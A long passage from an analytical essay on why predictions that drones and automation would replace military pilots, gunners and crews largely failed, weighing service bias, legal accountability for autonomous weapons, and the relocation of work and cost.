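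But an impartial admiral might also have chosen a tanker. A tanker meets friendly aircraft at an agreed place and doesn't have to find a target, survive air defences or decide whether to kill anyone. That made it an obvious place to start if the Navy wanted to learn how to run drones from a carrier.

The MQ-25 has been slow to develop even though the Navy wants it. The Navy planned to approve production in fiscal 2023, but changed the plan in December 2022 because of production delays and poor quality control at suppliers, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office. The first aircraft built for the Navy flew on 25 April 2026. Its operators set a route and give the command to start, and the aircraft then flies itself with a human on the loop (Boeing, *First US Navy MQ-25A Stingray completes test flight*, 2026). Production was approved in May (Lobeda, *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray secures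 Milestone C approval*, 2026).

In September the Navy ordered the first three production MQ-25s for $562 million, which also buys parts for three more. Deliveries should begin in 2029, about sixteen years after the X-47B's landing. By November, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*, the Navy was preparing to send an MQ-25 to a carrier for the first time. Some of the sixteen-year delay came from indecision about what to build. But more than ten years of it came after the Navy had settled on a tanker, so a long delay is poor evidence that a service is resisting.

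### Ehrhard's search for obstruction

Airmen call the accusation that pilots obstructed drones to protect their own roles "white scarf syndrome", after the scarves that early pilots wore. Ehrhard looked for cases of this in declassified documents and interviews with participants, and found none "of any consequence". He found that the service often spent too eagerly on drones that were not ready.

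In 1961, Air Force leaders, including the bomber general Curtis LeMay, backed a $70 million reconnaissance drone called Red Wagon. Harold Brown, a civilian official, stopped it because he wanted to spend the money on a crewed spy plane. In the early 1970s, almost all of the Pentagon's request for drone research came from the Air Force. Bomber pilots had also spent decades developing ballistic missiles, which threatened their main mission far more than drones did.

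Many of the drones failed on their merits. The most exotic was the D-21, which was supposed to photograph Chinese nuclear sites from around 100,000 feet at more than three times the speed of sound. The programme cost nearly $1.7 billion in 2010 dollars, by industry estimates. It flew four operational missions between 1969 and 1971:

- On the first, the guidance failed and the drone carried on across China until it ran out of fuel, probably over Siberia.
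- On the second, the parachute on the film package failed and the package sank.
- On the third, a US Navy frigate ran over the package.
- The fourth drone disappeared over China.

Even the drones that worked better had strong competition. Satellites could photograph China without violating its airspace. Before satellite navigation, drones also had no cheap and reliable way to fix their position. In the 1991 Gulf War, stealth fighters, laser-guided bombs and jamming aircraft destroyed Iraq's air defences, and the Air Force used no drones. Ehrhard concludes that the Air Force had generally invested in the better weapons.

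Ehrhard was not neutral. When the history appeared, he was special assistant to the Air Force's chief of staff, and its publisher was an institute that the Air Force Association had founded. But the research began as a doctoral thesis, and he reports plenty of evidence that counts against his conclusion. For example, in the early 1960s the head of Tactical Air Command, which ran the fighters, "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft". Several offices in the bomber command also turned down the drone that became the Lightning Bug before one general accepted it on the spot.

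The Predator's history is even harder to reconcile with a service that was keen on drones. In 1995 both the Air Force and the Navy refused to take operational control of it in Bosnia. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff, then reversed his service's position, partly because the Army looked likely to get the Predator. "If the Army took Predator, they would just screw it up," he said. Ehrhard himself concludes that nobody would have built the Predator if the decision had been left to the services.

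His evidence is strong against the claim that pilots blocked drones in general, but it bears much less on the question of who should fly them. Air Force pilots ran the Lightning Bug missions in Vietnam, and Fogleman staffed the first Predator squadron with experienced pilots. A service can be enthusiastic about drones and still let only its most prestigious profession fly them.

### Telling bias from judgement

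A service's refusal to use a drone can look like an attempt to protect its own role even when it had another reason. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Air Force had two reconnaissance drones ready in Florida, and the aircraft that would launch them was already taxiing when LeMay, a bomber general, had the mission stopped. A colonel who championed drones had asked him to stop it because a flight over Cuba would have given away a secret that the Air Force hoped to use over the Soviet Union.

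Self-interested resistance can also be correct. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, called for the Air Force to retire almost all of its 700 B-52 bombers and rely on ballistic missiles. He expected Soviet air defences to make the bombers' mission "untenable" by 1965. The bomber generals had a personal interest in disagreeing, but they were right. The B-52 went on to bomb Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, and is still in service.

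In a 2010 paper for the Air Force's staff college, Rafnson defended using officers as drone pilots, arguing that Air Force drones flew riskier and more complicated missions than the Army's. One would expect this position from an Air Force pilot. Allan Rutherford, the Navy captain who managed the early Predator programme, had also insisted on trained military pilots, which is more telling because Rutherford was not an aviator. Rutherford worried about flying such a large drone through crowded foreign airspace.

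The Air Force could have given the same drones and missions to pilots and to enlisted operators and counted the accidents, which would have been better evidence than anyone's opinion. It had enough flying for this, since its Predators and Reapers flew more than 300,000 hours in fiscal 2013. Suppose each group flew half of those hours, and the true rates were three serious accidents per 100,000 hours for the pilots and six for the enlisted operators. The expected totals after one year would be 4.5 and 9, a gap that could easily be due to chance. After five years they would be about 22 and 45, a gap that chance would be unlikely to explain. The lack of such a comparison doesn't prove bias, but it makes the old rule difficult to defend as a considered judgement.

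In 2010, when two wars had left it short of pilots, the Air Force stopped requiring drone pilots to come from crewed aircraft. If drones had needed such pilots, it should have dropped the rule when drones became easier to fly. The timing suggests that the rule had been stricter than the flying required, although an air force short of people might also sensibly accept more risk. Serious accidents were much rarer by 2017 than in the Predator's early years, so the new pilots evidently did no great harm, but they were also flying a better aircraft.

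The case of fighter pilots is different because, for most of this period, nobody could offer the Air Force or the Navy a machine that could do a fighter pilot's job. Resistance from officers might explain why nobody developed one sooner. To show that, a historian would need to find a workable design that officers rejected because it had no pilot. The closest candidates are the X-45A and the Navy's abandoned strike drone, but neither got far enough to show whether it would have worked in a war.

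## The view that law and command need an accountable person

On this view, military roles survived because the law of war and the chain of command both need a person who can be held accountable. Even an air force with reliable machines and no attachment to pilots would have to decide who is responsible when one of its weapons kills the wrong people. Forecasters saw pilots and gunners as people who do a job, and forgot that a commander or a court could also question them afterwards.

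### Three duties and a chain of command

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone who attacks. *Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. *Precautions* include checking the target as far as feasible, choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians, and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

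The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this law and wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that all three duties require a person to judge the particular situation. Proportionality is the clearest case. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but no common unit exists for comparing their lives with the value of destroying a radar.

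Distinction can be just as difficult because a target's status changes. A tank is always a military objective, but the organisation's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus, which is one only while it is carrying troops. Soldiers are protected from the moment they surrender.

With an autonomous weapon, people have to make these judgments earlier. The ICRC considers the attack to begin when someone activates the weapon, since nobody can assess anything after that. The commander must therefore be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. This is feasible for a gun that protects a warship from missiles for ten minutes in open sea, but close to impossible for a drone that circles a town for six hours looking for lorries, because the commander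 would have to foresee every lorry and everyone who might be standing next to it.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can also be guilty of crimes they never ordered. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes them responsible if they knew or should have known that forces under their effective control were committing crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish those crimes.

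Command responsibility assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime. A machine has no criminal intent, and punishing it would achieve nothing. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch concluded that the doctrine would therefore rarely apply to fully autonomous weapons. A prosecutor could still charge a commander who knowingly sent such a weapon to kill civilians, but it would be harder to hold a commander responsible who had good reason to think the weapon wouldn't kill them.

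### Sparrow's accountability gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow wrote the best-known version of this argument, *Killer Robots* (2007). Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are clearly trying to surrender. If a human pilot did this, there would be an obvious suspect. The argument that nobody could fairly take the pilot's place goes roughly like this:

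1. An army may use a weapon only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers can't bear it. They may have warned the army that the machine would sometimes attack the wrong target, and a machine that learns from experience will do things they could not predict.
3. The commander can't bear it. The more the machine chooses for itself, the less its choices follow from the commander's orders.
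4. The machine can't bear it, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine can't suffer.
5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared these machines to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility. His argument covers only machines whose choices are truly unpredictable to the people who make and use them, so it does not apply to a homing missile.

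The third premise has attracted the most criticism. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two military lawyers, reply in *Out of the Loop* that a person always decides to deploy the weapon and can answer for that decision. The ICRC, which wants much stricter rules than they do, also holds that a person always makes the decision to launch. On this view, a reckless commander can be held responsible, but it is still unclear who is responsible for a death that a careful commander could not have foreseen.

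Other critics deny the first premise, because ordinary wars cause many deaths for which nobody is to blame. A shell with a faulty fuse can kill a family even though the gun crew and the factory both took proper care. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, compare weapons to bridges. Society decides how often it will tolerate a failure, and engineers answer for meeting that standard. If they have met it and a bridge still collapses, there may be nobody to blame. The comparison seems to me too easy only if the tolerated rate is high, though even rare failures add up when an army uses a weapon 100,000 times.

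*Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) suggests a more practical solution, in which an officer agrees in advance to take the blame. An army could arrange this now, but it might only produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled. The battalion officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the second Patriot shooting may have been in this position.

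International law already holds states responsible for what their armed forces do, and a state can pay compensation without anyone being guilty of a crime. Governments still disagree about whether there is a gap in accountability. In March 2026, ThePrint reported that the chair of the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had said some want new rules to bridge "supposed accountability gaps", because existing law binds states and individuals but not machines.

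Keeping a person in the loop does not ensure that anybody will be held to account. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had authorised the shot. A Navy investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly shown the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The Navy court-martialled nobody. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

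The case makes it harder to believe that armed forces keep people in these jobs mainly to hold them to account. It doesn't refute Sparrow, who requires only that someone *could* fairly bear responsibility.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The central sentence, almost the same in both versions, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be *designed to allow* commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment ...".

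That requirement concerns design, but the directive also requires the people who authorise or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and to follow the law of war, safety rules and their rules of engagement. It requires realistic testing. A group of the department's most senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before the department develops them, and again before it fields them.

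The directive does not require a person to approve each target. It bans no category of weapon and does not define "appropriate". The United States told the Geneva talks in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that human judgment need not mean manual control. A commander who decides where, when and why to switch a weapon on may have exercised enough judgment.

Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. Both versions exempt supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or very heavy attacks, provided they don't select people as targets. The 2023 version extended the exemption to supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

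The other changes in 2023 were modest. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to intervention by an "operator" instead of a "human operator". The new version also set up a working group to help projects through the review, and added the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence. Neither version sets the number of operators a weapon should have or requires any of them to be a pilot.

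### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

Governments have been much more explicit about nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, and the White House announced that both had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This was a political statement with no means of verification, and it did not include Russia. The United States had already promised in its 2022 nuclear policy review to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to a president's decision to use these weapons.

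Supporters of human control usually cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a warning centre in September 1983. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He was right, but a different officer looking at the same screens might have passed the warning on.

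The Soviet Union also built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if a first strike killed the country's leaders. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the designers considered making it fully automatic but left the final decision to a few officers in a deep bunker. No treaty required this, so it is good evidence that military leaders can want a person in charge of a decision for reasons of their own.

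But leaving the decision to a person has protected very few jobs, even in nuclear forces, where governments insist most firmly on human control. In 1969 ballistic missiles replaced the crews of Britain's V-bombers in their main task, nuclear deterrence, as Sandys had predicted. The prime minister still decided whether to use the missiles, but nobody could recall one after launch. The United States normally has 90 officers on duty for about 400 land-based missiles, two in each of 45 underground centres. Four hundred bombers would need at least 400 crews.

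### Guns that fire by themselves

The US Navy has used the Phalanx gun since 1980 as a ship's last defence against missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears five kilometres away reaches the ship in about 17 seconds. In automatic mode, the gun uses its own radar to detect the missile and determine whether it is a threat, then fires and corrects its aim. A sailor can stop the gun but does not have to approve the shot.

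The ICRC counts such guns among the autonomous weapons already in use. It also finds that, with mines as the main exception, almost all autonomous weapons have a supervisor who can intervene, and that armed forces typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians.

These guns sometimes fire at the wrong target. During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and some of the rounds hit the Missouri. Navies kept using the gun because a crew that waited for a person to identify each missile might not survive.

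Phalanx also reduced the need for gunners. A battleship in the Second World War needed hundreds of sailors to work its anti-aircraft guns, whereas nobody has to sit at a Phalanx while it fires. Guided missiles were also a major reason those gun crews disappeared. The captain was responsible for the ship's fire in 1945 and still is, so the legal need for an accountable person did not prevent the navy from removing most of its gunners.

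### The Geneva decision of November 2026

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on possible elements of an agreement, including a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention.

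The experts agreed on a report on 4 September 2026, and several governments discussed it at a preparatory meeting the following week (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, machine-made transcript). Italy's delegate said the report recognised human judgment and control "exercised directly or indirectly". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced major changes at the last minute. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgment and control. A July draft had included four specific measures, which the ICRC had urged governments to keep.

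The same draft already lacked two rules the ICRC considered essential. One would have banned autonomous weapons that target people. The other, which earlier drafts had contained, would have limited the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

Russia told the United Nations meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. The United States praised the report's treatment of control and judgment but wanted several more years of work on how existing law applies. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye had said before the report's adoption that it understood the wording to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control. The wording probably doesn't constrain any of these governments very much, since so many can accept it while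 interpreting it so differently.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules, but the full conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to do so. Governments agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the regulations they suggest could be legally binding or optional.

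Campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Both countries want fewer limits on developing such weapons, according to ABC News. Because of the consensus rule, either country could have stopped the decision. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could view it pessimistically.

### One decision or a whole role

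Rules on autonomous weapons came too late to explain most of the failed forecasts. Directive 3000.09 dates from November 2012, after the deadlines for Westmoreland's automated battlefield and Congress's uncrewed aircraft had passed. By then the Pentagon had also cancelled the ground vehicles meant to meet Congress's other goal and ended the X-45A programme, the main basis for Flade's hopes.

Most of those forecasts did not require autonomous killing. Congress asked for "remotely controlled" technology, and Flade expected an operator on the ground to keep full control. An operator in Nevada can be held as accountable for a strike as a pilot in a cockpit. The law can therefore help explain why a Reaper has a crew on the ground, but not why an F-35 has a pilot aboard.

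Supporters of the view can reply that distinction and proportionality are much older than the directive, and that commanders wanted accountable subordinates long before anyone wrote a policy on autonomy. They are right, and Perimeter is evidence for this. But these duties apply to decisions, and a military role also includes other work. The duties give no reason to keep a supply-truck driver, a mechanic or a tank loader, since none of them decides whom to attack.

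Few legal rules govern how many people a force needs, even for decisions that a person must make. Suppose that each drone needs one decision about using force every four hours, and that each decision takes a person ten minutes to make properly. A person responsible for twelve drones would spend half of every hour on these decisions, and about half of all new requests would arrive while that person was busy with another. With 24 drones, there would be no spare time at all. A careful air force might therefore assign six or eight drones to each person, which would require far fewer people than one pilot per aircraft but still far more than a fully autonomous force.

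The number of people needed depends on how much judgment the law requires. If a ten-second review and the press of a button are enough, one person could nominally supervise hundreds of drones, so the lack of guidance from Geneva matters for jobs as well as for civilians.

### Whether written rules restrain anyone

Directive 3000.09 seems mostly to record what commanders were already doing rather than stop them from doing what they want. Its exemptions fit Phalanx and similar weapons that were in service decades earlier, and the Pentagon has published no case in which the senior reviewers refused a weapon. The lack of published refusals is weak evidence, because officers may drop projects they expect the reviewers to reject, and nobody outside would hear about it.

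Anti-personnel mines are a better test of whether a written rule can change what armies do, since armies had many of them and many officers thought them useful. After 1997, more than 160 states joined a treaty that bans them, and members destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The rule evidently led governments to give up a machine that does part of a sentry's work, which leaves more of that work to soldiers or other weapons.

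However, the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.

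## The view that the work moved to other people and saved little money

A rule that one person must answer for each strike does not determine how many other people the machine needs. On this view, forecasters counted the people a machine would remove but overlooked the operators, technicians, programmers and analysts it would require. The work moved from the cockpit or gun mount to a control room, workshop or contractor's office, and the armed forces saved much less than they had hoped.

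On American destroyers, the Navy used the sailors it saved on guns for new work, such as firing cruise missiles and defending against ballistic missiles. In the Second World War, a five-inch gun needed 15 to 27 sailors, and a Fletcher-class destroyer had a crew of 329. A modern Arleigh Burke-class destroyer needs only six sailors for its five-inch gun but still has a crew of 300 to 400, according to an Atlantic Council article by Daniel Vardiman, a US Navy fellow there.

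But the modern destroyer is more than three times as heavy as the old one and can do far more. The Navy gets much more out of each sailor, which is a saving even though the crew is no smaller.

### Where the people went

David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT, came to this view by building undersea robots. In 1988 he looked for a job at a laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, whose scientists had been exploring the seafloor in Alvin, a submarine with room for a pilot and two passengers. Many of his colleagues expected remotely operated vehicles to replace Alvin, and autonomous vehicles to replace those.

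The laboratory's new robot, Jason, hung from a ship on a long cable. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (2015), an excerpt from Mindell's book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, describes the control room on deck. A pilot steered Jason, an engineer watched its systems and the winch, a navigator moved the ship, and someone else changed the videotapes and kept the log. The chief scientist sat behind the pilot and directed the dive, and ten or twenty other people could crowd in to watch and argue about what they saw. Using Jason kept three people out of the deep ocean but required at least five on the surface. The scientists were delighted because many more of them could take part.

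Autonomous vehicles also had problems. In a 2015 talk at Google, Mindell described how James Kinsey, a younger engineer at the laboratory, wanted a vehicle to find hot springs on the seafloor by following traces of their water. Kinsey's probabilistic models of how the water spreads depended on assumptions about places nobody had explored. The vehicle was also hard to supervise because it made its own decisions. When it suddenly wandered off to the southwest, people on the ship could not tell whether it had found something or broken down.

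Mindell found the same pattern in space. Engineers on the Apollo programme at first imagined a computer with two buttons, one to go to the moon and one to come home. The astronauts ended up with a full set of instruments and controls, and Neil Armstrong used them to steer past a crater on the first landing. Soviet spacecraft of the time were more automated, although their computers were less advanced. Mindell concludes that the best system is often one that people can switch between more and less automatic modes. He calls this a "perfect five" on a scale of automation from one to ten.

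He therefore rejects the ideas that vehicles naturally progress from crewed to remotely operated to autonomous and that machines take over jobs one for one. He prefers to ask where the people are, who they are, what they are doing and when. The timing is easy to forget, because a programmer who writes a rule for avoiding obstacles is making a pilot's decision perhaps two years before the flight.

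Programmers may also have to keep working on a machine long after it enters service. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) cites David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from a panel advising on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Parnas argued in 1985 that military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. The Navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and trucks that carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. The missile shield would have to work the first time, because a war of 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs.

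Mindell does think full autonomy would suit well-controlled places that change little, such as college campuses and military bases, as he told IEEE Spectrum in *Why Fully Autonomous Robot Cars Hail From the 20th Century*. Elsewhere, engineers would have to understand the whole task and its surroundings before the trip began. That is especially hard on a battlefield, where an enemy is trying to do something the engineers did not expect.

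Mindell's claim that people are always involved is true partly by definition. If writing the software counts as involvement, no machine could be an exception, but a programmer's involvement doesn't keep a driver in work. He based his doubts about driverless cars on "40 years' worth of examples" from the sea, air and space, according to Engineers Ireland's *Not so fast*. Since then, companies have begun to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis on ordinary streets in several American cities. They still employ people to clean the cars and to advise them remotely when they get stuck. Mindell was therefore right that people would remain somewhere in the system, but nobody is in the driver's seat, as the forecasters had predicted.

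### When prediction becomes cheaper

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) give an economic reason to expect automation to create work for people. In *Prediction and Judgment*, they argue that AI makes good data and human judgment more valuable by making prediction cheaper.

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, explains that a decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank or a bus. Judgment means deciding how much each outcome matters, such as how much worse it would be to hit a bus than to let a tank escape. When bread becomes cheaper, people buy more of it and so want more butter. Similarly, an army that can make predictions easily will make many more of them, and each one may need a person to decide what to do about it.

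This does not apply to every task. If someone can state in advance exactly what to do in each situation, a single act of judgment can cover thousands of cases, and the machine can do the rest. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore sort tasks by how much data is available and how easily people can define the judgment beforehand:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment defined in advance** | Automation works well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (attacks on the wrong target) |
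| **Difficult judgment** | Machines advise and people decide (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

The Patriot's mistaken firing on the British Tornado fits the top right-hand box, because the rule for firing was clear but the data were wrong. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect tasks to move out of the top left-hand box in war, because an enemy can invent new tactics or tamper with the data.

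Suppose four analysts watch video from a group of drones and together report 40 suspicious vehicles a day. Software then takes over the watching and reports 500 a day. If an officer needs three minutes to decide what to do about each report, the decisions take 25 hours of work a day. At five hours of careful work per person, that requires five people, one more than before. If the software reports only 200 vehicles, two people are enough. If a commander can order the drones to photograph every vehicle on a certain road, nobody has to decide what to do about each one.

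Judgment can become more valuable without the military needing more people to exercise it, because a few very good officers might supply all of it. The economic theory behind the claim that AI makes humans more important is also qualified. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that prediction and judgment are complements "as long as judgment is not too difficult". In complex situations, they find that the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction makes it possible to automate the decision.

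The limits of automation also change. In 2023 Lindsay used a ride-sharing service as an example of partial automation, in which software found the route and sent the bill but a human driver still had to use judgment in crowded streets. Driverless taxis have since weakened that example. Georgia Tech, his university, quotes him asking when people will automate judgment, or whether some parts of it "cannot be automated". The argument is strongest for decisions about what a war is for and how many deaths it is worth, but few military jobs consist mainly of such decisions.

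### Staffing a patrol that never ends

The clearest evidence of relocated work comes from drones that watch one place all day and all night. A week has 168 hours, so the number of people needed to keep the seats in a control station filled is:

people = seats × 168 ÷ weekly hours each person spends in the seat

A Predator or Reaper crew fills two seats. If each person spends 30 hours a week in the seat, a round-the-clock patrol needs 2 × 168 ÷ 30 = 11.2 people, which rounds up to 12. Thirty hours is quite a lot, because briefings, training, illness and leave also take time. At 20 hours each, the patrol needs 17 people.

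These 12 people only fill the seats. The patrol also needs crews to launch and land the aircraft, mechanics to maintain it and analysts to study the video. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air around the clock, so the 12 would be only 7 per cent of the total.

Official figures for the number of people needed per drone patrol vary with whom they include. In 2015 the Air Force wanted ten two-person crews for each patrol, or 20 people, and had about eight crews. With ten crews, each person would average 16.8 hours a week at the controls over the year. CBO counted 1,020 people for a squadron of twelve Reapers, including supporting units and a share of administration. The Air Force generally assigns four aircraft to a patrol, so this comes to 340 people per patrol.

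For continuous surveillance, a drone probably needs fewer people than a fighter, although people often cite such numbers to show that it needs more. A fighter normally flies for a few hours and returns to base. To keep one F-16 over the same place all week, with pilots who can each spend 15 hours there, an air force would need 1 × 168 ÷ 15 = 11.2 pilots, the same number as for the drone. It would also need tankers to refuel the fighters.

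The Air Force nevertheless ran short of drone crews, because commanders wanted so many patrols. It flew 33 of these patrols, called "combat lines", in 2008, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force doesn't have enough drone pilots or sensor operators, GAO says* (2020). By 2015 it was flying 65 and had to cut back to 60 to give its crews relief. GAO found that the Air Force had more than quadrupled its requirement for drone pilots since 2008. The requirement rose by 76 per cent between fiscal 2013 and a later GAO review, while that for fighter pilots stayed about the same.

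A drone unit with too few people can keep its posts filled for a while by cutting back on training. In seven units that GAO sampled for a 2015 report, on average only 35 per cent of pilots had completed the training for all their required missions. The pilots said they could not train because their units were short of pilots. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2014 that the official staffing levels were also too low, because they left out some of the units' tasks. According to GAO, the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its targets in June 2020. It hoped to have enough by 2024 to give crews regular breaks from combat, but GAO found that the Air Force was not tracking its progress.

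Much of this was work that no pilot in a cockpit had done before. If a machine halves the number of people needed for an hour of surveillance and commanders then ask for four times as many hours, the workforce doubles. A forecaster who expected fewer people would be wrong, even though the machine had saved labour on every flight.

The staffing figures help to explain why headcount did not fall, but not why fighter aircraft still have pilots on board. If all of those pilots' work had moved to control rooms in Nevada, the Air Force might have employed just as many people, but the role of fighter pilot would still have ended.

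### What official cost studies found

If uncrewed aircraft turned out to cost as much as crewed ones, that could explain why the forecasts failed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* describes the belief that drones are more cost-effective as "conventional wisdom", but the evidence from official studies is mixed.

Some of the savings disappeared during development. CBO's *Options for Enhancing the Department of Defense's Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Programs* (1998) reported that the Pentagon was spending about $600 million a year to develop drones and had long had trouble getting them into service. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* later reviewed ten programmes and found that estimated development costs had risen by more than $3 billion, or 37 per cent, and that the average cost of buying each aircraft had risen by 12 per cent.

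The strongest official evidence against the view that automation saved little comes from CBO's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, which compared drones with crewed aircraft that also do surveillance and reconnaissance. It found that the drones cost less both to buy and to run per flying hour, and that they flew about twice as many hours a year.

The Reaper's cost advantage depends heavily on which aircraft it is compared with. According to the Atlantic Council, an hour's flight cost $737 for a Reaper and $22,397 for a U-2 spy plane at the rates the Pentagon uses for reimbursement. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) notes that CBO's broader measure of recurring costs puts the Reaper at roughly $5,000 an hour or less. The RC-26, a small crewed propeller aircraft, cost about the same, while the E-8, a converted airliner full of radar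 operators, cost $100,000 an hour. A good part of the Reaper's advantage therefore probably comes from being small and simple, which a crewed aircraft can be too.

CBO also compared two large aircraft, the uncrewed Global Hawk and the Navy's crewed P-8. The Global Hawk's recurring costs per flying hour were 38 per cent lower, but the difference shrank to 17 per cent once CBO included the cost of acquiring the aircraft. It shrank even though a Global Hawk cost less to acquire, at $239 million on average compared with $307 million for a P-8.

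An aircraft's price has to be spread over all the hours it flies. If a Global Hawk flew 15,000 hours before it crashed or wore out, its purchase price would come to about $15,900 per flying hour. For a P-8 that lasted 25,000 hours, the figure would be about $12,300. These lifetimes are invented, but CBO found that drones were destroyed at a considerably higher rate. The P-8 also hunts submarines and carries torpedoes, so even a fair cost comparison is between aircraft that do different jobs.

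### Global Hawk and the U-2

The Global Hawk competed more directly with the single-seat U-2, which first flew in 1955. When DARPA began the drone programme in the mid-1990s, it set a target price of $10 million per aircraft, or about $18 million in 2021 dollars. The Global Hawk became far more expensive than promised, although the later figure of $239 million is not directly comparable, because the target left out development and ground stations and the Air Force later ordered a larger aircraft.

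In late 2005 the Pentagon decided to retire the U-2 within about six years and replace it with the Global Hawk drone. Congress would not allow this until the Pentagon certified that it would lose no important intelligence. In January 2012 the Pentagon instead proposed to retire the Block 30, the version of the Global Hawk meant to replace the U-2. It said the drone was supposed to provide much the same capability for significantly less money, but the savings had not materialised.

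Congress blocked this plan as well. In April 2012, the Subcommittee on Tactical Air and Land Forces' draft *H.R. 4310—FY13 National Defense Authorization Bill* would have barred the Air Force from spending money to retire the Block 30 drones and required it to keep them operational until the end of 2014. In 2014 the Air Force reversed its position again and proposed keeping the Global Hawk and retiring the U-2, because the drone had become cheaper to fly, but Congress objected to that plan too.

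The Global Hawk drone was supposed to replace the piloted U-2, but the Air Force retired its Block 30 Global Hawks in 2022 while the U-2 was still flying. Under plans the Air Force announced in 2023, the U-2 would leave service in fiscal 2026 and the last Global Hawks, which carry a different radar from the Block 30, in fiscal 2027. Satellites and other systems would take over much of their work.

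This case supports the cost explanation better than the staffing figures do, because in 2012 the Pentagon chose a crewed aircraft over an uncrewed one and gave cost as the reason. But the cost comparison changed within two years. Much of the cost of a small fleet is fixed, so its cost per flying hour falls when it flies more. For example, a fleet with fixed costs of $200 million a year and additional costs of $10,000 per flying hour would cost $30,000 an hour if it flew 10,000 hours a year, and $20,000 an hour if it flew 20,000. An air force that flies a new drone less because it is expensive therefore raises the drone's cost per hour.

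### A warship with a crew of forty

The US Navy designed the Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, to need fewer sailors. The first one, USS Freedom, entered service in 2008. The Navy planned a core crew of 40, and about 75 people aboard with specialists and a helicopter detachment. The frigates that the ship partly replaced had crews of about 200. Under this plan, automation would reduce the work of running the engines and the bridge, and contractors on shore would do most of the maintenance.

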